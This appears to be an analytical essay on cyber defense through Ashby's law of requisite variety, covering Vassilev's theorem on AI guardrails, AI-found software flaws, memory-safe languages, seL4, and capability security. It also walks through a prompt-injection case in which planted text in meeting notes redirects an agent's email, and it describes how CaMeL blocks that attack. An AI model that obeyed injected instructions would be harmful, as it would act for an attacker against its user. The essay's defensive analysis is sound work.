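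A proof covers only what someone thought to state. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) describes a program that provably does no harm when its input is safe. The program downloads its input from a trusted website. If someone compromises that website, the proof is still correct, but its condition no longer holds. The defender still has to protect the proof's assumptions, but there may be far fewer of them than possible attacks.

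### Vassilev's theorem

Countering whole categories of attacks works only if a manageable set of rules can cover them. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of rules can cover the attacks on AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. If he is right, his argument is the best available case that the variety of attacks has no limit.

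A prompt is the text that a user gives to an AI system. The system's owner has a policy on which prompts are unacceptable and sets up guardrails to block them. Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the proof supplied with it is valid. He begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

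The main proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
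3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. Then someone could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, up to greater and greater lengths, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For large n, the total is far less than n bits.
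5. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The checker cannot prove how long the shortest program for x is, but a guardrail only has to determine whether x is forbidden. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". A one-line filter blocks all of these infinitely many prompts, even though for large n no checker can prove the statement in step 1 about any of them.

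The proof depends on the forbidden prompts being recognizable. The program in step 3 goes through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, so it needs a procedure for identifying them. A guardrail could use the same procedure to block them.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but he points out that it is still too large for any organization to test them all and far exceeds the number of guardrails in a policy. One rule can block any number of prompts, just as one bounds check can stop a million exploits, so this shortage of guardrails is not decisive, although the slogan version of Ashby's law implies that it is. The second proof also concerns the length of programs, so it has the same gap as the first.

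The paper's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and a student and someone planning a crime can ask the same question, so a filter that checks only the words may be unable to tell them apart. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. This is good evidence that current guardrails are weak, but it doesn't show that the attacks need an unlimited number of different responses. For instance, adding harmless sentences to one forbidden prompt can produce infinitely many prompts without producing infinitely many disturbances.

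Even if the theorem had no gap, it would cover only attacks through prompts on AI systems that contain something their owners want to withhold. It doesn't cover stolen passwords or flaws in ordinary software, and it doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that works. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev himself contrasts AI with traditional software, where previously unknown flaws have been hard to find and exploit.

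Vassilev also states the result for every AI system that relies on computation, including artificial superintelligence. A guardrail run by a general AI would therefore face the same limit, and anyone who accepts the theorem as support for premise 1 has to give up the hope that general AI can match the attacks. Vassilev's more modest advice is that defenders keep searching for adversarial prompts, keep updating their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.

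### Whether a search can exhaust the flaws

Premise 1 is easier to test in ordinary software. A program is a finite text, so it has a finite number of flaws, but that number could still be too large for anyone to find them all. Security researchers used to ask whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of the flaws attackers could use, and two people searching the same program will often find the same one. If they are dense, a repair hardly reduces the number left, and two searchers will rarely find the same flaw.

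Evidence from before AI was mixed on whether finding vulnerabilities depletes the supply. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the question as still open. They cite earlier research that found no clear depletion in mature software, and other research that found a decline in vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. By one estimate, other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. That low rate suggests that flaws are dense, but it could also mean that searching was slow and few people did it.

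AI made security flaws much easier to find. In early 2026 the Firefox team found 22 with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then another 271 with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. An elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws, according to Mozilla, and the browser's modular design lets people reason about whether it is correct, which should limit how obscure its flaws can be.

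But if flaws were dense, one would also expect to find 271 new ones in a browser that experts had searched for years. A sparse supply, unlike a dense one, should begin to run out, and by November 2026 it hadn't visibly done so. Braun and Kerschbaumer report that many recent Firefox releases contained more security fixes than before, although part of any rise in the CVE count would come from the new way of counting.

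Other projects show a similar rise. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that severe flaws at least a decade old turned up in widely used code several times as often as before. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports a steep increase in the Linux kernel. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, reports the same at curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations and some of the most heavily audited code in the world. Good reports to curl have not slowed, but some are now duplicates because several people run the same tools.

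Duplicates among the flaws found are more informative than the number found, which can rise simply from more searching. Biologists use duplicates to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If two tools each find 40 flaws and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. If only four are the same, the estimated total is 400.

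Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test that suggests the supply of flaws is large. The security company Echo had three AI models search the same three open-source projects, and 121 distinct potential issues remained after it removed false positives and repeats. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. On average, each model found about 48 issues and each pair shared about eight, so the fish calculation gives a total of roughly 300.

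Searches overlapped more in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared BigSleep, an AI tool, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer (a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs to see what breaks). In six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37. The overlap was 25% among the bugs they reported. Comparing bug reports tends to miss matches, so Groß also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of about 60%.

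In those six months, both tools searched newly added code, so new bugs kept appearing for them to find. Suppose developers add 100 flaws to a program each year and searchers then remove half of those present. The number present before each removal will settle at 200. If the searchers remove 90% instead, it will settle at about 111, but it won't reach zero while new flaws keep arriving. Mozilla warns in a footnote to its post that AI-assisted development could make code too complex for people to understand, with flaws increasing at least as fast as the ability to find them.

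The fish calculation also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Simecek and colleagues had ten small, inexpensive models look for the 95 known flaws, and told them which files to examine. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all the models together found 85. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C. Easy flaws that every tool finds make a search look more complete than it is, while using tools that are good at finding different kinds of flaw makes it look less complete than it is.

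The test also leaves out flaws that AI tends to miss, because AI originally discovered all 95. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used a harder set of six flaws linked to public reports about Mythos, and also gave the models the right files. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none.

Valsorda, who formerly led security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that a vulnerability report is no longer scarce knowledge, since attackers and maintainers can get the same results from their own models. The duplicates at curl support this view, and Echo's results count against it. Tests by Simecek and colleagues suggest how both results could occur. A single attempt found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts, and different models missed different flaws.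 Two searches may therefore have little in common, while many searches by attackers and many by defenders would mostly find the same flaws.

Most plausibly, mature software contains many flaws that AI can find fairly easily and an unknown number that are harder to find. Defenders can eliminate the easy ones if they repair flaws faster than they add them. Premise 1 overstates the problem for these flaws, because each repair removes a move that attackers would probably have found. For the harder flaws, the evidence doesn't yet support either side.

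Even if a search stops finding flaws, some may remain. Saxe cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared the search to fishing in a murky lake. Someone who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake or may just need a net. Some flaws can't be identified from the code alone. If a hospital allows only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, but its software also admits nurse practitioners, a searcher who doesn't know the rule can't recognize the mistake.

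Many damaging attacks use no software flaw. Saxe imagines a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that persuades people to hand over their passwords and card details, then uses them to get more computing power and make more copies of itself. Repairing every software flaw would not stop this worm.

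## How fixed design features lower the variety a defender must match

A defender who can't counter every move an attacker might make may still be able to change the outcomes of those moves. Ashby described this kind of defense in the chapter before he stated his law, using a tortoise and a fencer as examples. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the soft tissue inside, so the tortoise doesn't have to tell one bite from another. An unarmored fencer in a deadly duel has to watch the opponent closely, work out where each thrust is going, and parry it in time.

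Ashby counted bark, blubber and the human skull as shells too. He thought shells and fencing were fundamentally the same, because both stop the variety of the attacks from reaching what matters, such as the animal's blood volume. But he said the rest of the book would be about the fencer's kind of defense. The slogan that a controller needs as much variety as the disturbances comes from that part of the book and describes only that kind of defense.

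When Ashby returned to regulation after proving the law, he remarked that the outcome table, which includes the effect of a shell, may block some of the variety even if the regulator does nothing. He thought this was occasionally enough for survival, but that more often the regulator has to suppress some of the rest.

### What log k measures

In the extended law, V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R), the term log k is the variety that the shell removes. Here k is the number of disturbances that can lead to the same outcome while the regulator's response stays the same. Ashby introduced the term by returning to his five-row table. A regulator that always responds with α gets only three different outcomes from five disturbances, without regulating anything.

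Suppose attackers have 1,024 attacks (ten bits) and a defender has 32 responses (five bits). If no two attacks lead to the same outcome under the same response, at least 1,024/32 = 32 different outcomes will occur. The defender then redesigns the system so that, under any one response, each outcome results from 32 different attacks. The minimum number of outcomes falls to 1,024/(32 × 32) = 1. In bits, the minimum falls from 10 − 5 = 5 to 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, with the same attacks and responses as before.

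| Attacks in each column that end alike (k) | Fewest outcomes with 32 responses | Fewest responses that could give a single outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 4 | 128 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the fencer's position and the last is the tortoise's, where the defender makes the same move whatever happens and so doesn't need to detect anything. In the rows between, the design reduces how much the defender has to detect and do, but some active regulation remains. Like all of Ashby's minimums, these figures may not be achievable in a particular table, and they help only if the repeated outcome is acceptable.

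If the design fails and nobody notices, k returns to 1 and the minimum returns to 32 outcomes. The damage may be worse than that figure suggests if only one outcome is acceptable. When no outcome repeats within a column, that outcome can appear at most once under each response, so the defender's 32 responses can stop at most 32 of the 1,024 attacks, and at least 992 succeed. The defender would need 992 more responses to make up for the lost design by active regulation alone.

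Ashby counts the faults of an unreliable table as part of the disturbance. If a design may be either working or broken, the number of rows doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. If it is broken on 1% of days, independently of the attacks, the entropy of the disturbance rises by only 0.08 bits. That figure is an average over all days, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the design is broken.

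Checking a fixed design is still active regulation, but it usually takes much less variety than identifying attacks. The defender has to distinguish two conditions, working and broken, and may need only one response to a broken design, such as taking the system offline until someone repairs it.

Some shells also fail under sustained pressure. In *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn give a car's shock absorbers and a reservoir that evens out rainfall as examples of passive buffering. They say a buffer can dampen only "uncoordinated fluctuations". An unheated room, for example, can't stay warmer than the average temperature outside, however thick its walls.

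Spare server capacity is a buffer in this sense. It absorbs a short burst of unwanted traffic, but an attacker can fill it by continuing to send traffic. Like spare capacity, a bounds check makes different attacks end the same way, but an attacker can't overcome it just by persisting, because it rejects the ten-thousandth overlong message as reliably as the first.

### What a controller can do without looking

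Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), found a similar division between design and response in a more general setting, which includes systems with random noise. They compared open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, or feedback, which observes it first. A hand brake is open-loop because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing.

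Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's action. ΔH_closed is the entropy that the controller removes with feedback, which is the uncertainty about the system's state before the action minus the uncertainty after it. ΔH_open is the most entropy that the controller can remove without observing the state. I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how closely the action tracks the state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit more than ΔH_open.

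Their simplest example is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. If the controller doesn't read the digit, neither action makes it more predictable, so ΔH_open is zero. If the controller reads the digit and flips it only when it is 1, the digit always ends up as 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that misreads the digit 11% of the time, the controller gets about half a bit of information and can remove only about half a bit of entropy.

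A controller that can also set the digit to 0, whatever it was before, can remove the whole bit of entropy without any information. Touchette and Lloyd call an action dissipative if it takes several starting states to the same final state. Flipping the digit keeps the two starting states distinct, so it helps only a controller that knows the starting value.

The setting action is also a counterexample to a limit that Wang and colleagues state in their work on AI agents. They claim that the entropy of the controlled output is at least the entropy of the environment minus the capacity of the controller's information channel, and they conclude that a regulator whose channel is too slow will fail. A controller that sets every digit to 0 needs no channel, yet its output has zero entropy. Their inequality includes a term for information but none corresponding to ΔH_open.

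To apply the bound to defense, let X be the attack that has arrived and the final state be the outcome. Structural constraints contribute to ΔH_open because they make different attacks end in the same outcome without anyone identifying the attack. Active regulation contributes to I(X;C). ΔH_open also includes actions taken on a timer, so it doesn't correspond exactly to structural constraints. For example, a kiosk that reboots every night removes infections without detecting them, but rebooting is an action, not a fixed feature.

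If each pair of attack and response has one definite outcome, ΔH_open is exactly log k, where k is the largest number of times that any outcome appears in one column. A response that gives k attacks the same outcome can remove at most the uncertainty about which of them occurred, which is log k bits. The bound then has the same form as Ashby's extended law, with the information the defender uses in place of its full list of responses.

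ΔH_open needs to be defined carefully. For example, a defender may face four equally likely attacks and have two possible responses. Response α leads to outcomes *a, a, b, c* for the four attacks in order, and β leads to *b, c, a, a*. Always choosing α reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, from two bits to 1.5. A defender who learns only whether the attack is among the first two or the last two has one bit of information, and can get *a* every time. That reduces the uncertainty by two bits, which is more than the half bit from always choosing α plus the one bit of information.

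Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) covers such cases by defining ΔH_open as a maximum over all starting probabilities, not only the actual ones. If only the first two attacks could occur, α would remove one bit of uncertainty, so ΔH_open is one bit and the total of two bits is exactly what the bound allows. In this table, detection is valuable because it tells the defender which response will merge the attacks that might have arrived. The shell and the fencer together do better than separate tests of each would suggest.

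The bound has two limitations that matter for defense. Like Ashby's law, it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It also covers only one round of looking and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the many-round version "very weak", because that version guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit.

*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful result for control that goes on indefinitely. To keep a system steady, a controller must receive information at least as fast as uncertainty about the system would begin to grow if the controller suddenly stopped. The system's own behavior therefore sets the minimum rate.

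One of their examples is a binary digit that noise flips at random, at a rate γ in each direction. To keep the digit at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, where ρ is more than a half, a controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ))

bits of information per unit of time. If the noise flips the digit once an hour on average, keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least half a bit an hour, and keeping it there for 99% takes at least 6.5 bits. Shielding that halves the flip rate also halves both minimums. The controller doesn't have to become any better at detecting flips.

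They also consider a particle in a landscape shaped like a sombrero, with a peak in the middle and a circular trough around it. Holding the particle near the peak takes a constant supply of information, because the particle rolls away by itself. In the trough it rolls back if something pushes it up the side, so the controller needs information only to hold it more precisely. Designers can sometimes choose which position a system will be in. For example, a door lock that stays shut when its electronics fail has its secure state in the trough. The disturbances in these calculations are random noise, whereas an attacker would look for a way out of the trough.

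### Accepting more outcomes

A defender can also reduce requisite variety by enlarging the acceptable set. This doesn't have to mean lowering standards, which Ashby called trivial. A company that otherwise couldn't accept the loss of its customer database can accept it if good backups let it restore the data by the next morning. The company has to make the backups before the attack, but it doesn't need to know what kind of attack it will be.

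Redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose a website runs on three servers, each either working or not, which makes eight combinations. Suppose also that an attacker can cause any of the eight and that no outcome repeats within a column. If the owner requires all three servers to keep working, only one combination is acceptable, and the owner needs at least eight responses. If the website can run on a single server, seven of the eight are acceptable, and the minimum falls to two.

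This calculation counts the combinations without weighting them by likelihood. Three identical servers have identical flaws, so an attacker who can disable one can probably disable all three. Redundancy works much better against independent faults or when the servers run different software.

A defender can count the same backup in two ways. If the outcome is the state of the database just after the attack, the backup makes more outcomes acceptable and raises V(A). If the outcome is the state of the database the next morning, restoring the backup is a response that brings many attacks to the same result, so the gain counts toward log k. Either is valid, but a defender who counts the gain in both places will overestimate their safety.

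Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish several stages at which engineers can stop a fault from doing lasting harm. Engineers can avoid the fault, or detect and correct the resulting error before the system fails. If the system does fail, they can make the failure safe, as when a faulty train stops. The last stage, which Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience, is recovery, as when a railway changes its signals after a crash. Each later stage involves more disruption and usually greater loss.

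They warn that resilience is not directly applicable if the harm is irreversible or existential. Recovery cannot make a stolen secret private again or bring back people who died in an attack on a hospital. Ashby wrote that when each disturbance threatens death, every outcome has to be good. Yampolskiy takes the same view of advanced AI, writing that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". In such cases V(A) stays small however much the defender spends on recovery.

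Structural constraints can still help. A company that never collects its customers' medical records can't lose them, and a thief who takes an encrypted disk but not the key learns little. These measures work because they change the outcome of an attack, so nobody has to reverse the harm later. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also using resilience techniques to detect near misses early enough to add controls before a system becomes dangerous.

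### Paying for the variety at design time

The main objection to treating the shell as a way around the law is that someone has to make it. Ashby held that designing a machine is itself selection, because the designer reduces many possible machines to one. He suggested measuring how much selection a design needs by imagining that the designer has to give all the instructions by telephone, and counting the bits sent.

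In these terms, someone who buys one of three radios, an engineer who chooses one of three circuits, and a listener who turns a switch to one of three positions have all done the same thing. Each has supplied log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Designing is like setting a switch permanently. A structural constraint is therefore a response that the defender chose in advance, so the defender still seems to have supplied its variety.

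This is correct, but the amount of selection made at design time needn't equal the variety of the attacks. In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If a stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible shades, choosing every dot takes almost 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks the final form from three submitted designs, she supplies 1.6 bits. Both figures are right because they measure selection from different sets of possibilities, and neither set depends on what may later happen to the stamp.

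The same is true of a defense. A programmer who picks a memory-safe language from a list of eight makes a three-bit choice that may block a million exploits. Rewriting a large existing program in that language could take millions of bits of further choices. So the objection doesn't show that a defender must match the attackers' variety at design time, but it does show that we can't assume log k is negligible.

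Ashby explained how a small choice can have a large effect. Suppose the voltage supplied to an apparatus fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast for its owner to correct by hand. A catalogue offers a television set, a voltage stabilizer and a frequency changer. By choosing the stabilizer from these three items, the owner gets years of protection. Under the law, a process can't yield more selection than went into it, so the selection beyond the owner's choice must come from elsewhere, in this case mostly from the manufacturer's designers. Many customers can benefit from the designers' work, just as thousands of programs can use the same memory-safe language.

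Even without a catalogue, building a machine can require fewer choices than doing its job by hand. If a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between heating and cooling, its owner must supply 36,500 bits a year. Ashby supposed that the owner could build a thermostat with 1,000 bits, as many as ten days of manual corrections require. Over the year, this would reduce the bits the owner must supply by a factor of about 36. Like a fencer, the thermostat still has to respond to each disturbance. A lid and thick insulation would reduce the number of corrections needed, and the owner would also have to choose them only once.

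Whether a constraint is worthwhile depends on how often it will be useful. Suppose one takes 1,000 hours of work to build and another 100 hours a year in upkeep and lost functions. If it saves an hour on each of 500 attacks a year, the hours saved will equal the hours spent after 1,000/(500 − 100) = 2.5 years. At 100 attacks a year, they never will. But this calculation counts only the work saved in responding, not the damage prevented. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, the constraint may be worth building even for an attack that comes once in a decade.

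A designer can find a good design among a vast number of candidates if the parts can be tested separately. Ashby imagined a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings. The number of combinations has 70 digits, which is too many to try. But if each input affects a separate part of the machine, and the designer can test each part alone, then 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials are enough. Designers can also spend months on a problem that a defender would otherwise have to solve during an attack.

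Testing parts separately is not enough if the parts interact. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail when every component is working as specified, because of interactions nobody anticipated. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A designer who has tested 50 parts separately may know very little about how they behave together. The design constraint, chosen early, also has to be right for attacks that don't exist yet. If attackers find one that it doesn't cover, the designer has to choose again, whereas a defender who counters attacks individually might only have to learn a new response.

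### What a constraint shuts out

Animals have sensitive skins and seek new experiences, even though blocking variety helps protect them. Ashby explained this by distinguishing two forms of variety. Some of it threatens the animal directly and has to be blocked. The rest is information, which the animal can use to defend itself against what its shell lets through. A shell that kept out both would make active regulation harder.

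Shells can also block their owner's commands. In another of Ashby's exercises, a controller wants to send 20 bits a second to a system while noise adds five. The system's fixed structure absorbs some of the noise, so without regulation only two bits a second would get through. The regulator therefore needs to receive two bits a second about the noise instead of five. But it must also pass on all 20 bits of commands, so its output has to carry at least 22 bits a second. A structure that let nothing through would block the controller's commands as well as the noise.

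Suppose a company converts every email attachment into a picture before its staff can open it. Malicious code in the attachments no longer runs, whatever its form. The formulas in legitimate spreadsheets don't run either, so staff who need them will ask for exceptions or send their files some other way. Each exception restores some of the variety that the conversion removed.

The drawbacks of a constraint therefore depend on how cleanly designers can separate attacks from legitimate uses. Programs rarely need to write past the end of a buffer, so a bounds check blocks almost no legitimate use and adds only a little running time. But many people need to open files from strangers, so blocking those files would also block legitimate uses.

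## How well structural constraints have held against real attackers

Programmers have now used memory-safe languages in programs large enough to show whether automatic bounds checks work as well in practice as in theory. The biggest published test is Android, Google's phone operating system. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which don't check bounds automatically. Google's programmers now write a large part of the new code in Rust, which gives them similar control over the machine but prevents most memory errors. Rust does this either by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it tries to access memory out of bounds.

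Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over the same period (Google, 2024), and to below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

The counts are better evidence than the memory-safety share, which can fall just because other flaws multiply. Google estimated 36 memory-safety flaws for the whole of 2024. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android's total fell from about 290 to 150, while flaws of all other kinds rose from about 70 to 115. The improvement is in the errors that Rust prevents, and attackers can still look for many other kinds.

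Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is a small sample, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 flaws in five million lines, which would still make the density some 900 times lower. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have searched the C and C++ code for many years, and more of the flaws in the younger Rust code may still be undiscovered.

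Rust's guarantee also depends on programmers being careful where it doesn't apply. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, sits in blocks marked "unsafe", which programmers need for jobs such as controlling hardware. If those lines were as faulty as C, one would expect about 200 flaws in them. Vander Stoep says Google doesn't know for sure why the actual record is so much better. He suggests that most of Rust's checks still work inside these blocks and that reviewers examine them more closely.

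The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google caught it before public release. Attackers couldn't have exploited it on phones with Android's hardened memory allocator, which puts "guard pages" around some blocks of memory. A program that writes into a guard page crashes, which is usually much better than letting an attacker take over. The crash also helped Google's engineers find the flaw, though more slowly than if the crash reports had made clear that an overflow was the cause. Google is still trying to make this allocator mandatory for other phone makers.

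This constraint seems to have saved Google's programmers work. They had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and they spent 25% less time reviewing Rust. Google also did not have to rewrite all of Android, because the share of memory errors has changed with the language used for new code. Leaving old code in place works best if it yields few new flaws, but Lbath and colleagues found a rise in decade-old flaws, which suggests that AI may be changing this. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is more than the estimated total for 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same components.

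### Formally verified software

Memory safety removes one kind of error from many programs. Formal verification proves that a single program's code does what a written specification requires, which can remove many kinds of error from that program.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows and cannot depart from the specification in any other way. At that time, the proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and the project took about 20 person-years, which helps explain why so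 little software has a proof like this.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid hackers to test the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). At the start, the hackers took over an ordinary quadcopter. After engineers rebuilt its software with formal methods, the hackers had six weeks and the source code but couldn't take it over again. The engineers then used seL4 to divide the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, into compartments. They gave the hackers control of the camera's compartment, but the hackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

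Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, including the copy of Linux in the camera compartment, so verifying a fairly small part was enough to contain many attacks. But six weeks of attacks by one team is a mild test compared with years of exposure to well-funded attackers who have AI.

AI is also making proofs easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write code and prove that it met them. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating system, but the models are more than a year old, so current ones probably do better.

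Defenders don't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small, fixed program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. A defender could therefore use a very capable AI to build the defense and then run the result without any AI. Someone who understands the system still has to check that the specification describes the right behavior.

### Limits on what a program may do

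On most computers, a program runs with all the rights of the person who starts it. If malware takes over a photo viewer, it can also read that person's email and tax returns. Capability-based security avoids this by giving each program only the capabilities it needs. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants certain rights to it. If a viewer holds only a capability for one photo, an attacker who takes over the viewer can access only that photo, whatever method they used.

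The kernel has to enforce the limits correctly, and seL4's proof covers this. People also have to set the limits narrowly. A viewer with a capability for the whole disk is no safer than an ordinary one, and people who are tired of granting rights one at a time tend to grant too many.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. Their system, CaMeL, doesn't try to recognize the hidden instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The agent has to look up the details in a shared file of meeting notes, where an attacker has put a false address for Bob.

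1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which will read the notes, find the document and Bob's address, and send the email.
2. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and extracts the document's name and the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow confidential documents to go to an address from an untrusted file, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

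The attacker can corrupt the address but can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. This restriction holds even though, as Vassilev points out, there are infinitely many malicious prompts, because the interpreter doesn't have to identify any of them.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that face prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Provable means that if the interpreter works correctly, no injected text can produce an action that the policies forbid. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text in its calls to language models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

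Someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving them unread. It also doesn't stop lies that involve no forbidden action, so the agent can repeat an attacker's false hotel review in a summary. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program opens a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the visits learns the number. Some useful requests, such as "do whatever my boss's email asks", don't fit the design because the plan has to come from text that an attacker might have written.

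### Filters and ultraviolet light

Public health also has barriers of this kind, such as air filters. A filter removes particles by their physical properties, so it works on a virus that nobody has seen before, whereas vaccine developers must first identify the pathogen they are targeting. HEPA filters, a common high-grade type, capture at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometers across.

Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, kills or inactivates many kinds of airborne microbe but barely penetrates human skin. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria into a chamber whose ventilation changed the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4%, as much as another 184 air changes an hour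 would have. The amount in the air is inversely proportional to the rate of removal, so raising the rate from 3 to 187 air changes an hour leaves 3/187, or 1.6%, of the bacteria.

Unlike a bounds check, the lamps only reduce the dose of germs. An attacker could cancel that reduction by releasing about 62 times as much of the bacteria. The lamps also do nothing about germs that spread by touch, food or water, and bacterial spores such as anthrax survive much higher doses of ultraviolet light.

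Results in buildings have been weaker than in the chamber. A randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, tested germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas. Residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents could still catch infections in rooms without units, so the trial doesn't contradict the chamber result, but it shows how much protection can be lost when a barrier covers only some routes.

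### Secure foundations against advanced AI

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that the world needs secure computing foundations, and must be safe from cyber attack, before it can be safe from general AI. Even if the first such AI is contained, they expect the knowledge of how to build others to spread, and some people to release theirs. Those AIs would find vulnerabilities in the systems they met and invent attacks. They would be limited only by the mechanisms that other systems use to enforce agreed rules, and those mechanisms are no more reliable than the operating systems and hardware they run on.

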